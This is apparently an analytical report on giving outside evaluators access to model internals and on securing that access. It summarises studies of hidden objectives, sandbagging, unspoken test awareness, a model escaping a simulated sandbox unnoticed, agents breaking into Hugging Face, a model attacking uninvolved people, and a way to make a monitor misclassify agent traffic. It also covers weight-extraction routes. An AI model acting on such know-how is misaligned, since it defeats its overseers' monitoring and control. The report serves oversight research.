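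This is a weak argument against releasing dictionaries. An attacker has to change the model's activations to use one, so a dictionary for a closed model wouldn't help them. With an open model, most of the danger comes from releasing the weights, because an attacker who has them can already retrain the model, which often works better than using a dictionary, as the AxBench results showed.

The argument for withholding is stronger for monitors that inspect a model's activations while it serves customers. If a company publishes the monitor it runs on an open-weight model, an attacker can try requests on a private copy until the monitor misses one. Companies have good reason to publish how such a monitor works and how often it fails, but to keep the monitor file itself private.

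Developers also have commercial and privacy reasons to withhold tools and data. The dimensions of a dictionary reveal the length of the model's vectors, and its labels may give clues about what was in the training data. Example texts could expose customers' conversations. Raw activations are even more sensitive, because a rival could train its own model to imitate them. A developer can avoid the privacy problem by using only public texts and reduce the commercial one by releasing material about an older model.

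Companies that had to give away their results might do less interpretability research or not announce it. The mouse study is mildly reassuring because scientists went on creating new mice. But academics gain from citations whether or not anyone pays them, so the finding may not apply to companies.

The objection that interpretability makes AI more capable is harder to answer. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or other languages. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was persistently representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This clue led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Any developer could use the published code to find similar faults and build a better product.

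Published findings about model internals can contribute to new model designs even when no code is released. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Later that year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used tests based on induction heads to design H3, an architecture meant to handle long texts more efficiently than a transformer. They needed only the published description, so withholding dictionaries or trained models would have made no difference.

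Secrecy might not have delayed the spread of NLAs by much either, because other researchers were close to the same idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a closely related method at about the same time. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed something similar in 2023.

Large developers have their own interpretability teams and can rebuild most published tools, which university groups and small non-profits often can't do. Publishing a tool therefore probably helps outside researchers more than it helps frontier companies, although smaller AI companies benefit too.

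### How well the biology carries over

The economists counted additional research as a benefit, which is reasonable for work on a gene linked to an eye disease. Someone who worries about AI progress would count some of the additional research as a harm, and citation counts can't settle that disagreement. The biology studies are good evidence that restrictions reduce research, but they can't show whether the restrictions are worthwhile.

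The studies also compare some genes or mice with others, so they don't show how much research happened in total. Some of the scientists who avoided a Celera gene presumably worked on a different gene. Similarly, an interpretability researcher who can't study Claude will probably study Llama or Kimi. How much is lost depends on whether findings about one model hold for another. The loss is probably small for questions about how transformers add numbers, and large for questions about whether Claude behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested.

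Withholding seems to do more harm in AI than it did in genomics. The public genome project could sequence the same genes as Celera from anybody's DNA, and everyone knew it would finish within about two years. Nobody outside Anthropic can recreate Claude's activations, and no deadline forces the company to publish them. Models also go out of date much faster than genes do, so some delayed research won't happen at all.

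A developer that has made a dictionary for its own open-weight model should publish it along with the weights. Anyone with a few hundred GPU-hours can make a dictionary for one layer of such a model, so withholding an existing one gives little protection against a determined attacker and mostly makes poorer researchers repeat the work.

### Partial release

Celera and DuPont both allowed research under conditions, and their results suggest that free access with conditions is better than a costly licence but worse than free access without them. Celera's terms did worse than the public domain. The DuPont agreements did better than the expensive licences they replaced, even though DuPont kept its commercial rights. NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* describes the aim as allowing research without preventing the company from earning an appropriate return on commercial uses.

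Under the agreements, DuPont gave up any claim on discoveries that academics made with the mice. A developer that shares activations or a dictionary under a research licence could ask users to identify themselves and forbid them to pass on the files, but it should not ask for ownership of their discoveries or the right to approve their papers.

Developers can also release weights after a delay. In August 2025, xAI published the weights of a Grok model from 2024, when it was already selling Grok 4. A developer could promise a similar release when it launches a model, with a fixed date so that researchers can plan for it. Williams's results suggest that even a one-year delay would hold back research, and old weights can still be misused. But a late release is much better than none for researchers who want to repeat a published experiment.

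In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan proposed a form of vetted release. Researchers would publish most work widely, but they would first show work that could substantially advance AI capabilities only to a small group of trusted people and organisations, who could object before publication. This favours people who already know the right researchers, and the newcomers who benefited most from the mouse agreements would hear about new methods last.

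Vetted downloads suit material that would do little damage if it leaked, such as activations from public texts. One leaked copy of a closed model's weights is enough to make them public permanently, so a developer can keep the files and let researchers work on a secured system instead of offering downloads.

The easiest improvement would be to let outsiders choose the examples. Anthropic's researchers chose the published Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At that rate, if outsiders submitted 200 prompts and Anthropic published every graph, about 150 would probably be unsatisfying. Readers would then see how often the method fails on Claude, and Anthropic would not have to release any weights.

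## What outside evaluators learn from access to internals

An outsider who submits prompts and gets back graphs can see how well Anthropic's method works on Claude. A safety evaluator usually has a harder question, such as whether a model is hiding a goal, or whether it could do something dangerous that it failed to do in a test. Most evaluators outside the developer try to answer such questions by prompting the model and reading its replies. Access to internals is worth providing only if evaluators learn something from it that they wouldn't learn from the replies.

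### The argument in 2024

Casper and colleagues argued that outside evaluators learn more when they have access to a model's internals. At the time, publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had involved only black-box access and limited documentation. Their main objection to black-box access was that evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so their tests can show that a failure exists but give little evidence that none do. A developer that knows the test questions can also train a model to answer those well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

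An evaluator with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that break a model's safeguards, which is often more efficient than guessing. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to look for dormant abilities, which matters because researchers have found that training on a few harmful examples could almost entirely undo a model's safety measures. Training data and documents let the evaluator trace a fault to its source and avoid repeating tests the developer has already run.

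The paper's example of what interpretability could add is a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor trains a classifier on the model's activations to detect whether a user has said they are conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, the model is unlikely to pander to users' politics. The logic is sound, but the test would rarely be conclusive, because a model that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact somewhere, whether or not it panders. The auditor then has to go back to testing the model's behaviour.

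Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques. They did not compare auditors who had different access to the same model, but later experiments did. Three members of the group worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies and would benefit from wider access.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The best-known study is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, and to conceal that motive. A reward model is a second network that developers often use in training to score a language model's answers. The researchers invented an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and added documents about it to the training text. They then trained the Claude variant to act on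 47 of these biases. It ended up with dozens of odd habits that all came from the same hidden motive.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to elicit the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts, as a paying customer can, and did not find the objective.

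People usually cite this result to support deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered. The three successful teams had both the internals and the training data, which included documents describing the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this model depended crucially on the training data. They also describe a follow-up in which Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented study. So the SAE may have helped partly by finding the documents that described the biases.

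Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed their own test to remove this advantage. They trained an NLA (the tool that turns activations into text and back) and an SAE on general text that didn't mention the study. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to find the root cause of the model's habits. According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without any training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and read descriptions of this as a known reward model bias.

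This result comes closest to showing a gain from activations alone, but even here their contribution is hard to separate from that of the weights. An NLA starts as a copy of the model under study, and this model had been trained on text about the invented study. The verbaliser may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants the right answer, but the result required retraining copies of the model, which takes much more access than reading its activations.

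The researchers also knew at which layer to train the NLA, because earlier work had located a feature for reward model bias there. Output from an NLA trained at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not their connection to reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would probably have to train NLAs at several layers.

The NLA agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Repeating the audit would help. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success with this probability:

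- with an NLA: 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72%, up to 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%
- without one: at most 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

But the auditor would then have ten reports that mostly disagree, and no answer key for picking the right one.

Access to the training data could make the NLA unnecessary. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing. Agents with all the training data did worse, because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there, and the NLA did help them. SAEs didn't reliably help in any condition. NLAs helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

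### Where better prompting wins

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) present the strongest contrary evidence in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country. Half the versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

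An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded across all 56 models with chat alone and with one additional tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue, without the chat format | 58.0% |
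| Many prompts for the model to answer as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many replies that the agent's side begins and the model finishes | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the improvement came from the number and variety of the helper's prompts.

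The study tested five white-box tools. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. SAEs and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely words, helped little on any type of model. Tools that helped with the easier models often made results worse on the harder ones.

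Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence and still not help the agent. The agent sometimes barely used the tool, couldn't separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. A stronger auditor might do better with the same activations. The comparison also somewhat favoured prompting because three of the white-box tools read activations from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the helper model could write new prompts based on the agent's hints. An evaluator with both kinds of access could run the helper's prompts and read the activations they produce.

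I find it less surprising that prompting won here than that it lost in the hidden-objective test.

AuditBench tests whether auditors can identify what a model does, and they can observe a behavior like flattery directly in the model's replies to them. The hidden-objective test requires auditors to work out why a model behaves as it does, which its replies may never reveal.

The best-performing tools need slightly more access than a chat website provides, because the evaluator must write the start of the model's reply or remove the chat format. A developer can allow both without revealing any activations. On AuditBench, this access and a helper model together improved results by up to 22 percentage points.

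*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models with planted biases in clinical decisions. All three white-box tools it tested helped an auditing agent uncover biases about race, but steering lowered the agent's recovery score for biases about age by 0.21. Prompting alone worked better on models that stated their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79), so it is likely to be weakest on models that rarely do.

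### Models that underperform on purpose

An evaluator who tests a model for dangerous abilities has to assume that the model is trying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined what happens when it isn't. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, two that deliberately did badly on certain tests and three that performed normally but had distracting habits. A second team had to identify the models that were doing badly on purpose.

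That team first spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes of the activations. It identified one of the two underperformers but wrongly flagged all three normal models. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it also identified the second underperformer. Its final score was two out of five, below the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

Probes did better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one underperformer across many tests, but they also gave false alarms on normal models, and the team couldn't tell which readings to trust. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders and other methods, already knowing the answers. Some looked promising, but there was no strong evidence that they would have changed the result.

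Fine-tuning was the most useful form of access. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored full performance in every underperforming model. Some normal models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only needs to know how capable a model is can still train it briefly and measure its score, without determining whether it had been holding back. The developer has to allow fine-tuning for this but doesn't have to share the model's activations.

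The study covered ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team tried to identify which were underperforming. The underperforming models had been made to hold back, and a model that did so without being made to might not recover its full performance as easily.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters because a model may behave better when it expects to be checked. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the model may represent this internally without writing it down.

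Anthropic used probes and an activation verbaliser to look for cases where Claude Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't say so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives the results as 6.5% for unspoken awareness and 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. If the internal measurements are right, reading the text alone would have missed most of this awareness. Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 takes destructive actions while coding. It found signs of awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it.

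Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether these readings changed when they should. They compared tests with real use, steered the model's activations towards or away from test awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests. The readings moved in the expected direction each time, though some differences after the prompts were rewritten were small enough to be noise.

The percentages depend heavily on the counting rule. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the whole conversation as aware if the NLA's description of any one of them mentioned a test. Under this rule, a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of conversations. The rule can also miss awareness. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA's descriptions showed less awareness than the written text did, because 50 tokens were a small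 sample of a very long answer. The readings are good for comparing tests, but a reading of 16% doesn't mean that the model was aware 16% of the time.

To test whether a model behaves differently when it is aware of being tested, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. They measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly withholding information relevant to the task. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two experiments used different sets of cases.

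Apollo Research cites this experiment in arguing for white-box access, but the experiment used no activations. It required the model's raw reasoning and the ability to change it, which a developer could offer without giving access to activations. The evidence for changing activations comes from Anthropic, which suppressed test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, as it had in Sonnet 4.5, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. Changing activations is useful mainly for models whose written reasoning doesn't show test awareness.

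Later figures vary widely depending on what is counted. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being evaluated influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In a separate AISI test, the same model considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. The 43% counts only cases where internal readings linked awareness to something the model did, while the 96% counts any consideration of the question. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Measuring that effect is more useful than measuring how often awareness occurs when a model considers the possibility in nearly every run.

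### Less to read in the written reasoning

Written reasoning has been the easiest way to see what a model is doing, but AISI has found that it is becoming less informative. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same work for general readers.

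*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. The article also reports that newer models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

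AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with the model's own safeguards off, in a simulated environment with weak safeguards. The model escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor, which could see only the model's actions, caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

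These results don't show that activations can replace the missing text. To test this, AISI would have to run an activation monitor on the same tasks and count how many of the unnoticed escapes it caught.

An evaluator can learn a lot without internals. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations and read the model's reasoning. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as evidence of a fault even when the model concludes in its reasoning that they are simulated. Reading the text can't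 settle whether the model acted on this conclusion or produced it as an excuse, but examining its activations might help.

### Which access produced which result

People often group all these findings under "white-box access", although the evaluators needed quite different things. The table separates them.

| Access | Best evidence that it adds something | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prompting | Raised success on AuditBench from 35.5% to 58.0% | Much smaller gains on models trained with example conversations |
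| Raw reasoning that the evaluator can edit | Showed that test awareness affected o3's behaviour | Newer models can do more without writing it down |
| Training data | Led agents quickly to the invented Oxford study | Works only if the cause is in the data and the auditor searches the right part |
| Fine-tuning | Restored the performance of every underperforming model | Improved some normal models too |
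| Reading activations | NLAs raised success from under 3% to 12–15% | The NLA itself required training on copies of the model |
| Changing activations | Revealed more misbehaviour in two Claude models | Steering made audits worse in two other studies |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the rows, but they are a rough guide to what to try first. Flexible prompting and editable reasoning require little from a developer, and each produced a clear result. Fine-tuning is the best-supported way to find out what a model can do. The case for activations is strongest when the evaluator needs to know why a model did something or to stop it from recognising a test.

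### Who ran the experiments

Developers ran or helped with most of these experiments. Anthropic built the hidden-objective model and the NLAs, and some of its staff co-wrote AuditBench and AISI's study of underperformance. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on o3. Developer involvement doesn't always favour the developer's own methods, since AuditBench found that SAEs, which Anthropic helped to popularise, gave little benefit. But the researchers usually knew the model well and had advantages an outsider might not have, such as knowing which layer to examine.

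Outside evaluators often work with much less. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based its review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers in that position can find gaps in an argument, but they can't discover a problem that the developer missed or left out. AISI based its review of GPT-6 Astra on its own tests. The review, which according to The Stack appeared in OpenAI's model card, confirmed OpenAI's account that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors.

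None of these studies gave independent teams different levels of access to the same commercial model. Marks and colleagues came closest, but only one of their teams was limited to prompts. A better study would give some teams access only to the training data, others only to activations and others only to fine-tuning, with several teams in each group. It would also include some models with no hidden behavior, because AISI's contest showed how easily auditors wrongly flag them.

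## Inspecting a closed model without taking its weights

A study like that on a commercial model would require the developer to give several outside teams access to the model's internals. Developers worry that someone could copy the weights, learn enough about the design to build a rival, or use a version without safeguards to cause harm. After Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, a full copy soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

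### Rating the risks

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to work out which kinds of access create which risks. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), drew on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on separate consultations. In total, 39 experts took part, including AI company staff, evaluators and security specialists. Some of them, along with other specialists, reviewed drafts in early 2026. Google supported the project.

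The result is a matrix of access types and risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means the access helps noticeably, and a low rating means it helps only a little. The table shows the ratings most relevant to inspecting internals.

| Access | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Bypassing safeguards |
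|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Medium | Low |

The ratings describe how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Ordinary prompting gets a high rating for bypassing safeguards, so a developer that refuses access to internals still faces that risk.

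The matrix is too coarse to settle what access interpretability researchers should get. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and the high rating for theft reflects the danger that somebody copies the weights directly. An evaluator who reads a few activations through a controlled interface can't do that. "Changing internals" similarly combines fine-tuning, which can leave a lasting backdoor, with steering, whose effects end with the run. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to be able to steer models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Letting them steer is much less dangerous than letting them alter the stored weights.

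### Sending the code to the weights

NDIF lets researchers send their code to a shared model. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, proposed using this approach for closed models too. Bau and colleagues later called this "open inference" and compared it to the web. A website's owner keeps the server's code secret, but anyone can examine the page that reaches their browser. Under open inference, the developer keeps the weights and training methods secret, while approved users can read and change the model's calculations as it runs.

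The main protection against theft is an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the system. With a total limit of one gigabyte a day, copying the 2,000 gigabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

The limit works no matter how well a thief disguises the data, because the system only has to count bytes. But it has to apply to all users combined, because if 200 accounts could each download a gigabyte a day, a thief who controlled them all would need only ten days. A thief could also round each weight to four bits, which would cut the download time from 2,000 days to 500 but make the stolen model slightly worse. Bau argues that a theft would use up all the users' combined bandwidth for months or years, so a watchful operator would notice it.

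Most interpretability results fit under the limit, but the data needed to build a feature dictionary does not. The table uses the Kimi K2 figures given earlier.

| What leaves the system | Size | Time at 1 gigabyte a day |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe | 14 kilobytes | About a second |
| A finished dictionary for one layer | 1.9 gigabytes | 2 days |
| All the weights | 2,000 gigabytes | 5.5 years |
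| The activations for training that dictionary | 33,000 gigabytes | 90 years |

Researchers would therefore have to train the dictionary inside the system. The operator would need to provide tens of terabytes of storage and spare GPUs, and let outsiders' training code run for hours. The finished dictionary could also stay inside, and researchers would download only its labels and test scores.

### What an egress limit doesn't stop

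An egress limit protects a model's full weights much better than it protects smaller secrets, such as the number of layers and the length of the vectors, which fit in one line of text. Anyone who reads an activation learns its length. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients can also help an evaluator reconstruct a model's embedding layers or even its weights.

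A model's final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token. If a user can see both the vector and the scores, each prompt gives a set of linear equations for the numbers in the matrix, and with enough different prompts the user can solve for all of them. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, the matrix has 8,192 × 128,256 numbers and takes up about 2.1 gigabytes. A download limit that protects a trillion-parameter model for years would let a user download this matrix in just over two days.

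A rival could also collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them. A gigabyte of English holds roughly 250 million tokens, so a few days' allowance could be enough, and the operator would need a separate, much lower limit on generated text. Harmful instructions could fit within even that limit, since a plan for a cyberattack might take up a few kilobytes. To prevent misuse, the operator has to vet users and check what they ask the model to do, which also means seeing the evaluator's test questions.

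The developer has to trust whoever runs the servers to guard the weights and stop users' code from reading them directly, and the evaluator has to trust the same operator to run the right model and report the results honestly. Bau suggested that the NSF-funded service could begin as a neutral host, with other providers adding stronger protection for closed models. So far, the models on NDIF's public list have open weights, so its record doesn't show whether this approach would stop a determined thief.

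### Supervised work at the developer's offices

Evaluators can also work where the model is held. Banks and courts have long used secure rooms for confidential material. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable office at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In US patent cases, experts may read a company's source code on a secured computer, but they can't take copies away, and the company's lawyers log each inspection.

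*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes similar arrangements for AI companies. Evaluators would work on site, use company laptops and have roughly the same access as employees doing similar work. The company could log what they do and screen their notes before they leave. It could also require a waiting period before they join a competitor, as US law does for senior bank examiners who want to work for a bank they supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

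Two frontier developers have hosted such work. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's software misclassify the agents' traffic, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. Someone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed this.

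In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

These visits show that companies can let outsiders in without losing their weights. They are weaker evidence about interpretability work, because the evaluators studied monitoring systems and agents' behaviour rather than activations, according to Charnock and colleagues. If a company gave visitors its internal interpretability tools, they could train dictionaries or steer the model without moving any large files.

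Supervision creates problems for both sides. Egress limits can't stop visitors from remembering what they see, and visitors may overhear conversations about unrelated projects. The company watches the evaluators work, so they can't easily keep their test questions secret from it. Other researchers can't repeat the work without the same access. Evaluators also have to trust that the company has shown them the systems it really uses, although they can check this through staff interviews and internal records.

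### Sealed hardware

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators and developers equally need protection from each other. Test questions can end up in a model's training data, even by accident. Confidential computing tries to protect both sides with an enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read.

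*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a private key for signing messages. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a second, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of all the software it has loaded, and signs the hash with its private key. This signed hash is called an attestation.

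The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed to run. They also check that the statement includes a fresh number they supplied, so that nobody can send them an old statement. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test questions only after these checks pass. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

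*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite this way. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts. A 2024 trial had used the public GPT-2 in place of an Anthropic model, so the Gemini pilot was the first to protect a secret model and a secret test together.

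The protection was weaker than the announcement suggests. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". But an enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer work together to break it, and here the cloud company was also the model's developer. Trask and colleagues report that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. The evaluators couldn't inspect all of Gemini's code because some of it was proprietary, and AVERI accepted this limit. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild every part of the system to confirm its fingerprint.

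Physical attacks are a further weakness. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract the keys used to prove that Intel's enclaves are genuine. It therefore matters to an evaluator who has physical access to the server. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had already called it unclear how well existing hardware would resist a determined attacker.

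The pilot also used only one GPU and a small model well behind Google's best, and the evaluators sent prompts without looking at any activations. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the partners published the method but no score for Gemini. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the hardware does.

### Reading activations inside an enclave

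*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, extends the idea to model internals. The architecture in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* has three parts:

- an enclave that holds the model
- a standard "instrumentation interface" through which evaluators make measurements without seeing the weights
- a controlled exit that checks and limits what leaves

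A standard interface matters because interpretability research is exploratory. In the Gemini pilot's system, both sides had to approve code before it ran. A researcher who tries 100 small experiments in an afternoon can't wait for 100 approvals. With a standard interface, the developer could approve a set of operations once, such as reading a layer or adding a steering vector, and the researcher could combine them freely.

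The paper formally claims that the exit bounds the risk of someone extracting the model. This is weaker than claiming that nothing can leak, and the paper analyses the remaining risks. It also describes three ways to set up the system, each of which divides trust differently between the parties. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

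Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested how fast a similar system would run. McCann-Sayles and Verma report the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclaves and supplied the ones used in the test. The test ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 GPUs. The enclave added 5–7% to the running time in ordinary use and 33–38% with tools attached for reading activations.

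The difference comes from how GPUs receive instructions. Normally, the software records the list of operations for each token and replays it with a single command. A replay skips the hooks that copy out activations, so the researchers had to turn this feature off and send every operation separately. This required many more messages between the main processor and the GPU, and in an enclave, encryption slows each one.

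The percentage doesn't include the larger slowdown from switching off the replay. In a set of timings that apparently comes from another model, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tools attached, and 2.168 seconds with the tools inside an enclave. The enclave run therefore took almost five times as long as normal, mostly because of the tools. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest sending operations separately only for the layers a researcher wants to read, which should recover much of the lost speed.

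Training inside an enclave also looks affordable. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) found that fine-tuning language models in enclaves was 18–32% slower. If dictionary training slowed by the same amount, the 12 GPU-hours estimated for Kimi would become 15 to 18. If collecting the activations took 38% longer, the GPU bill would rise from about $1,400 to $2,000. Tinfoil ran a Kimi model on eight newer GPUs in an enclave, so the hardware can already hold a model with about a trillion parameters.

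This is a large improvement on the prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025), which ran models in enclaves on ordinary processors and cost 21.7 times as much as using a GPU. Slow speed is no longer a good reason to refuse this kind of inspection.

Misuse is harder to deal with. If the enclave hides an evaluator's prompts from the developer, the developer can't see whether somebody is using the model to plan an attack. The two sides could agree on a filter that runs inside the enclave and blocks dangerous answers, but an evaluator testing for dangerous abilities needs to see whether the model can produce such answers. In that case the filter could withhold the text and release only a score, but then nobody could read the answers to check the scoring.

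### Mathematical proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. After running the model, the developer produces a proof that weights matching the fingerprint gave this output for this input. Anyone can check the proof, and a false one has a negligible chance of passing.

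These proofs are slow to produce because the developer has to turn every step of the calculation into equations and then do extra cryptographic work on each one. Functions such as softmax are especially hard to convert because the equations allow only addition and multiplication. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, which a GPU normally completes in well under a second. At that speed, 200 prompts would take about two days. Newer systems are probably faster, but frontier models are also far larger.

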